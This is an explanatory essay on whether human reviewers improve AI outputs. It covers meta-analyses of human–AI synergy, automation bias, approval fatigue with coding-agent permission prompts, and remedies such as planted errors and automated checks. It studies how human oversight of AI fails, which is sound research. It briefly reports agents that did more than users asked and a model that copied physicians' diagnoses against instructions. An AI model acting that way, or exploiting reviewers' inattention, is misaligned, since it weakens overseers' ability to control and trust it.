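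Some cases should go to a person regardless of the probabilities. Besides low confidence, Cheng and Cheng list large financial or operational consequences, unfamiliar situations and legal requirements as reasons to involve someone. They also suggest revising this list based on past decisions, so that if people keep approving a certain kind of action, the agent may eventually do it alone. At the bank, that would turn a mandatory approval into a rule fixed in advance. This would be safe only if the analysts had actually examined what they approved, which the bank can't tell from a log of approvals. It could find out by slipping payments it knows to be fraudulent into the queue and counting how many the analysts approve.

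## Does giving a human the final say make outputs more accurate?

An operator with the final say can replace a wrong machine output with a right one. She can also replace a right one with a wrong one, so her effect on accuracy is a difference:

change in accuracy = share of cases she corrects − share of cases she spoils

Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases and an operator who corrects 40% of the model's errors and overturns 5% of its correct outputs.

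| Model's accuracy | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 93.9% |

She is equally skilled in every row. A better model leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. If a is the model's accuracy, c the share of errors she corrects and s the share of correct outputs she spoils, she raises accuracy only if

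(1 − a) · c > a · s

At her rates of fixing wrong outputs and spoiling correct ones, the reviewer improves accuracy as long as the model is less than 88.9% accurate. If the model were 99% accurate, she would reduce overall accuracy if she spoiled more than about 0.4% of its correct outputs. A reviewer who improves accuracy can therefore start to reduce it when a bank upgrades its model and changes nothing else.

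*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was right and the person's own judgment was wrong (21% of cases), people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right (13% of cases), people kept their own answer 80% of the time.

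People corrected the AI's wrong answer in about 10% of all cases and changed its correct answer to a wrong one in about 14%. Final accuracy works out to roughly 73.5%, lower than the AI's 77% but higher than the 69% people would have scored without it. These are rough calculations from averages over very different tasks.

Researchers call it augmentation when a human and AI together outperform the human alone, and synergy when they outperform the better of the two working alone. On these averages, there was augmentation but no synergy.

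### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for both effects in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. If scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points between the groups' averages.

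Compared with people alone, people with AI did better, with a g of 0.64. Compared with whichever partner was stronger alone, the combination did worse:

| Experiments included | g for synergy |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing text, images and so on) | +0.19 |

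The figure for creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

One group of researchers used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better by itself. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine filling-in to the AI.

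Most of those experiments used fairly simple classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Augmentation was g = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and synergy in those was g = −0.35. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

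These averages are a poor forecast for any particular bank's or hospital's system, because more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments, not chance. The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, which may be unlike the rest, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight outliers. Its baseline is also slightly too high, because when the human and AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment probably had some luck. The augmentation figure may be too high, since smaller experiments showed larger gains, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

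The automated extraction may contain errors too. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they treat as a sanity check rather than a formal test. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-paper decisions, and found no wrong numbers in another 30 papers.

Findings about what makes collaboration work are even weaker. The 2026 analysis tested many features one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests or for features that tend to occur together. It found that people gained more when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference.

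*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and raises a different objection, that the experimenters paid too little attention to human learning. This is plausible, because an analyst who works with a model for a year and hears how her cases turned out could learn where it fails, while a participant in a one-hour experiment has little chance to.

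### A trial with physicians

Access to GPT-4 did not help physicians much in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) describe in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better way for physicians and GPT-4 to work together would help. The researchers gave GPT-4 written instructions to analyse each case independently, list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, comment on each diagnosis and invite discussion. They did not retrain the model.

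Seventy U.S. physicians took part, 39 of them still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they had to propose three diagnoses with evidence for and against each, choose a final diagnosis and recommend up to three next steps. Other physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who or what had written them.

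The researchers assigned sessions at random to one of two workflows. In the first, 27 physicians gave the case to the AI and could use its analysis from the start. In the second, 43 physicians wrote their own answers using ordinary references such as PubMed and Google. They then showed the AI the case and their answers, and revised or kept what they had written.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
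| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI alone, but that is a median.

The order made no clear difference to the overall score. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 3 points higher, with a margin of error from about 2 points lower to 8 points higher, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of 10. But they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

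There are two plausible reasons. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI's analysis was more persuasive when physicians read it before forming their own view, and on these cases the AI usually gave good answers. The AI may also have been less useful as a second opinion because it copied the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 29 cases from each workflow, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's "independent" analysis 48% of the time when it had been given them, despite explicit instructions to ignore them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

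When the AI gave a second opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This reverses the roles in the opening sum, because here the AI corrected some of the human's answers and spoiled others.

The 75% baseline is the score of the second-opinion physicians' own first drafts, not that of a separate group, so some of their 7-point gain may have come from looking at the case again. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the improvement over the 2024 trial, which used the same cases. But 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this trial, which could explain part of the improvement. The difference between the AI alone and the assisted physicians was small enough to be due to chance. The trial therefore gives no evidence of synergy and does not show that the physicians held the AI back.

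A meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with language models did not consistently outperform the AI alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI-assisted physicians did not perform significantly differently from the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

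### Human alone or AI alone?

In the physicians' trial, physicians with AI did better than the 75% for physicians without it, but slightly worse than the 87%. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that only the first comparison matters in the clinic, where the question is whether AI improves physicians' performance.

Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors took nearly the opposite view in an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, a medical journal. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some, perhaps many, clinical uses by 2030. One of the four runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The American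 Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both say AI should support physicians' judgment.

The right comparison depends on which options are available. A hospital that must leave the decision to a physician can only choose whether to give her the AI, so it needs to measure augmentation, meaning how much better she does with the AI than without it. A bank that already lets its model block payments automatically, and is considering paying analysts to review the blocks, needs to compare the reviewed results with those of the model alone. Comparing them with the results of analysts working alone would make almost any review process look good, because a strong model would raise the analysts' score even if they spoiled more of its outputs than they corrected.

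The essay relies heavily on the 2024 meta-analysis, whose −0.54 is an average over experiments in which the AI was stronger, and some pairings do better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant does not respond. The reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every requirement when they worked alone, but with its help they were generally more accurate than both the AI and their unassisted selves, and they caught most of its mistakes.

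In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered quiz questions with the help of two AI systems. People alone got slightly more than a third of the answers right, a randomly chosen AI got a little over half, and people and AIs together got 81.7%. Always picking the better AI for each question would have scored only about 75%. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from what both AIs had proposed, so much of the human contribution was choosing well between the AIs' answers.

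### Dividing the work

A weaker partner can add something if it has different evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model this with a person and an AI who each hold a number of clues, some of them shared. Suppose each is right 80% of the time alone. With the best possible weighting of their evidence, their joint accuracy would be

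- 88% if they share no clues,
- 83% if they share half,
- 80% if they share all of them.

In this model, a person who weighs the evidence correctly never does worse than she or the AI would alone. She can lose accuracy by counting clues she shares with the AI as new evidence, or by giving the AI too little weight. For example, if a person who is right 80% of the time makes the first mistake with an AI that is right 72% of the time and has no information she lacks, her accuracy falls to about 79%. Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from 643 people who had answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Those paired with GPT-4o, the stronger of the two AI models tested, would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers. In a simulation, giving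 the AI the right weight raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points for people paired with GPT-4o and by almost nothing for those paired with the weaker model.

The bank could change which cases the analyst reviews rather than how she reviews them. Suppose the model is 90% accurate overall, as before, and the bank can identify 200 of the 1,000 cases on which it is only 70% accurate. If the analyst reviews only those 200, she corrects 24 of the 60 errors and spoils 7 of the 140 correct outputs. Accuracy rises to 91.7%, whereas it fell to 89.5% when she reviewed every case. This assumes she is as good on the difficult cases as on the rest, which may be optimistic.

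It also assumes that the bank can find those cases. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to find such cases with GPT-5-mini and over 420 online participants, on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. On 8.9% of the questions the model was wrong and people were right, so perfect selection would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Selection by confidence reached only 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

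Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. They improved mainly where the model's suggestions were right, and they did not become significantly better at catching its errors. The participants were not specialists, so experts might help more, but newer models also make fewer errors for them to catch.

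In a study with 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team, AI assistance brought no improvement on average because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports Rajpurkar's suggestion that the AI should read the cases on which it is confident and clinicians should read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

In a design by Berger and colleagues, a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. In simulations on the ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in every one, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, twice as often as people who received its advice changed their minds. The design requires a second human judgment in 22% to 49% of cases, and it needs people who are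 competent on their own. On hotel reviews, where people did barely better than chance, it was less accurate than some versions of AI advice that came with explanations.

A human and an AI can also do different parts of the same case. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments that divided the work this way showed more augmentation and more synergy. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In most of the other experiments, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then chose between the two answers.

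*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared texts about end-of-life care. Thirty healthcare professionals rated the texts' medical validity. An estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for texts by the AI alone.

### What average accuracy leaves out

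Accuracy counts all errors equally, even though a missed fraud costs the bank $200 and a wrongly blocked payment only $20. Suppose the operator who lowered accuracy from 90% to 89.5% was reviewing payments. If the 40 errors she corrected were all missed frauds and the 45 errors she introduced were all honest payments she blocked, she saved the bank $8,000 and cost it $900. If she instead released 45 frauds and 40 honest payments that the model had blocked, she cost the bank $9,000 and saved it $800, with the same change in accuracy.

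An arrangement can also be more accurate on average but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In Berger and colleagues' data, the design with the second person did better overall because the AI was usually right. When the AI was wrong, that design produced the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than simply giving people the AI's advice. A hospital that cared most about the AI's worst errors might reasonably prefer to give people the advice, despite the lower overall accuracy.

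Preventing rare disasters is the strongest reason to keep a person involved, but experiments provide very little evidence about them. An error that occurs once in 10,000 cases would appear in only about 5% of experiments with 500 cases, and some experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images. One disastrous error could do more harm than thousands of needless overrides. But the operator has to notice the error to prevent that harm, and may have stopped looking closely after approving a long run of correct outputs.

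Experiments are also likely to undervalue information that the model lacks. The physicians in the trial and the AI read the same written case, including the history, examination and test results. In a clinic, the physician would have gathered those facts herself and might have noticed something that never reached the record. When the bank's analyst telephones a customer, her clues overlap less with the model's, in Kong and colleagues' terms, so she can improve on its output even if she would be much less accurate than the model when working from the same data. An experiment that doesn't allow the call would not measure that improvement.

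## Why do operators accept wrong outputs and reject right ones?

An analyst with the final say can accept a wrong machine output or overrule a right one, and the same person often does both. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, people made both errors, but they rejected correct AI answers far more often than they gave up correct answers of their own.

Operators make these errors for several reasons, so the remedies differ. Fewer requests might help a tired analyst, but not one who has forgotten what fraud looks like.

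### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine output that their own evidence contradicts, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. Each image came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

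| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was correct | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, though five people are a small group. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and that no patient depended on these readings.

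In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

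Operators also miss things because the machine has not marked them. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was also small, and the researchers deliberately chose examinations with many AI errors.

Training may not stop operators from accepting wrong outputs. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received GPT-4o's suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse.

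The trial may show the effect of bad information rather than of automation, because it compared wrong advice with right advice. Errors in a textbook would also have made the physicians do worse. To isolate the effect of automation, the researchers would have needed a group that received the same errors from a person. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians saw identical wrong advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent.

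The reply seems right, and if physicians trust advice in general, a course about the weaknesses of AI addresses only part of the problem. The trial can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because every participant had taken it.

### Failing to notice that the machine has got worse

Operators are supposed to notice when a system that used to work stops working. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians.

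Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using two visual displays of the sound and an AI's classification. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its classifications by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

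Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half first gave their own classification, then saw the AI's and could change their answer. Psychologists call this second method cognitive forcing, because people have to think about the case before they see any advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people catch the AI's errors.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Some participants judged each recording before seeing the AI's verdict, and the accuracy of these unaided judgments did not fall significantly. So the recordings had not become noticeably harder, nor had fatigue made these participants worse at listening. Their final answers were less accurate than their unaided ones because they changed correct answers after seeing the AI's verdict.

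Judging before seeing the AI's verdict did not help overall. In the last block, people who had judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who had seen the verdict first.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) did. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants who judged first lost confidence in their own unaided judgments sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although those judgments were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

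That would have been sensible at first. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time on her own, and her errors are independent of the AI's. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right.

| AI's accuracy | Cases on which they disagree | Disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 22% | 86% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
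| 0% | 80% | 0% |

If the AI is as accurate as advertised, a participant should accept its answer in most disagreements. By the second block, she should mostly keep her own. Her best evidence that the AI has changed is how often they disagree, which rises from about one case in five to four in five, but few people seem to keep a mental count. A participant who realized what was happening in the last block could have reversed every AI verdict and scored 100%.

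Outside the experiment, a fault might be subtler or intermittent, and a physician would normally know more about the patient. Reliability also fell in the same order for everyone. The last block combined the wrong verdicts with the mismatched pictures, so Schlicker and colleagues can't tell which of the two was mainly responsible for the results there.

### Anchoring on an answer seen first

Anchoring keeps people close to the first answer they see. This does no harm when that answer is good, as the AI's answers usually were in Everett and colleagues' trial. But an early answer can also influence which evidence people collect, so they may never find the facts that would refute it.

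Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 doctors to decide whether to give a new treatment to each of 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and half as "lowly sensitive". The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The correct effectiveness rating was therefore 50 out of 100. In a second experiment, with 118 other doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the treatment, so the correct rating was 0.

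| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating of the treatment | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective treatment | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective treatment | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless treatment | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless treatment | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' own choices made it harder for them to see that the treatment was useless. A doctor who gives it to 23 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients will see about 16 of them recover. Of the seven she leaves untreated, about five recover. The recovery rates are about the same, but she has seen three times as many recoveries with treatment as without it. In the second experiment, doctors who treated more patients tended to rate the treatment higher.

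People overrate useless treatments even without an AI, especially when most patients recover anyway, so only the gap between the two labels, about 20 points in each experiment, can be attributed to the AI. Vinas and colleagues concede that the doctors may have been reasonable to defer to the AI, since they knew nothing about the disease and normally work with classification systems that others have tested. But they argue that at least the ratings should have reflected the recoveries the doctors had just watched.

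The bank could make the same mistake if its analysts call customers only about the kinds of payment that the model scores as risky. They will then find fraud only among those payments, and every case will seem to confirm the model.

### Losing skill and awareness

In 1983, Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less its operator practises the task and follows what is going on, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them makes people worse at oversight.

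An operator who rarely does the task can lose the skill, and a beginner may never acquire it. Even an operator who keeps her skill can lose track of what the system is doing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on programmers who supervise coding agents and become so distant from the code that they struggle to find and fix even simple faults. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

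The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

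Even at face value, this result covers only doctors working without the AI, so it doesn't show how well they check its output. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the AI misled people even though their unaided accuracy held up, so keeping one's skill is not enough to avoid being misled. Mitchell and colleagues' claim is plausible, but it draws on studies of many different tasks. They also worry that, because developers often train models on human feedback, careless approvals could train the next model to treat mistakes as acceptable.

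### Approval fatigue

A coding agent such as Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day's work. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 97% alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts, since careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic also ran an automated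 check on the same commands, using a separate program that reviews each action.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so a person reviewing commands after the check would have caught about 5% of those.

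Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, though careless testers might also have got through more prompts and so faced more of the later commands. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the early commands, when they had seen few prompts.

Some participants may have had little reason to care, because they worked in an artificial environment where none of the code was theirs. A user with her own files at risk might look more closely. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making the automated check the default for most individual and team plans from 14 August. Its data from real use also favour the automated check, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained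 serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Users also approve bad actions because the prompt may omit information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Many users also turn prompts off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission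 checks off.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Warning developers about the danger is therefore unlikely to be enough, although the pattern may arise because heavy users hear about more incidents and see more approval prompts.

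Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that reviewers gradually approve more AI output and comment on it less. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

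Yu and colleagues think habit fits these facts better than justified trust, because people who had good reason to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. The agents received updates during the study that may have improved their code, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality.

Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) give some support to the explanation that operators accept outputs out of habit. Software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore mean only that people are tired or in a hurry.

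### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated it in five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one, 361 people played admissions officers predicting how well business students would do. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts, some did both, and some did neither. They all then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's, at a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came close enough.

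Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were less likely to choose a model after seeing its forecasts, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model was more accurate than the people in every study. The proposed explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people kept relying on an AI that had stopped working, perhaps because its errors were harder to see. Dietvorst's participants repeatedly saw the model's forecast next to the true result, whereas Schlicker's had to work out from the sounds and pictures whether the AI was wrong. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw outcomes, but a single recovery could not show that a label was false.

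People's wariness of machines shows in how they weigh advice. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that people took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a human, as though they needed more evidence before agreeing or disagreeing. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 163 studies with over 80,000 participants, which found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and otherwise preferred humans.

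Experts are better at resisting wrong suggestions but may be worse at accepting right ones. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for early signs of cancer in the gullet disregarded correct indications from an AI in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI, and they were more confident than the others whether or not it was right. The same self-confidence may have protected the very experienced readers of the brain scans from wrong suggestions.

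### Do the remedies work?

A useful remedy has to help operators tell right outputs from wrong ones, because one that only makes them more sceptical can lower accuracy. For example, if a model is 90% accurate and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but spoils 5% of its correct outputs, their combined accuracy is 89.5%. If a warning raises those rates to 50% and 7%, she corrects 50 errors in 1,000 cases but spoils 63 correct outputs, and accuracy falls to 88.7%.

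**Judging before seeing the advice** still leaves the operator to decide who is wrong when she and the machine disagree. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents judged mammograms before seeing an AI's assessment. When they then changed a rating, the AI had sometimes drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, but the main reason they gave for changing only their confidence was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

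The bank can also count how often analysts' independent first judgments differ from the model's. If the disagreement rate doubled in a month, someone should investigate, even if no analyst had noticed anything. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers, who can follow a system across many patients, are better placed to detect faults than a physician under time pressure. They also think that judging first may help preserve skill, though it takes longer.

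**Nudges** worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026). Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

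The traffic light may have been more than a "nudge", because it came from the average rating of three other language models and so gave the physicians new information about which recommendations were wrong. The trial can't separate its effect from that of the general accuracy figure, but the light is more likely to be the cause, since an overall figure doesn't identify the bad recommendations. If so, the gain depends on how well the checking models detect errors, and the light would be green for a mistake they shared with ChatGPT. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests a related safeguard, showing radiologists the probability of each output. This would help only if the probabilities were calibrated.

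Planted test errors are a good way to measure attention. Anthropic's dangerous commands were planted errors, and without them the 97% approval rate would have remained ambiguous. The bank would need to plant a fair number of frauds. If an analyst catches 16 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%.

It is much less clear whether planted errors also keep people alert. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a full procedure for science, in which the reviewer establishes the answer independently, puts one known error into a verified reference and recalculates the quantities from the original inputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and never counting an override against them. Neither paper tests what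 it recommends. Dietvorst and colleagues' results also suggest that analysts who keep seeing the model fail may begin to reject its good outputs, so the bank should tell them afterwards which errors it planted.

**Fewer and larger decisions** look promising because users reject plans thirteen times as often as they reject permission prompts. But a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind or prefers another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that she would spot a dangerous step. An agent can also do things that an approved plan doesn't cover. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they had been asked to do. Planting the same danger in plans and in prompts would test whether users catch it more often in plans.

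Anthropic lets the automated check handle routine actions, which also saves time. Manual approval resumes if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Judging by its own experiment, they would need to be more careful than the testers were.

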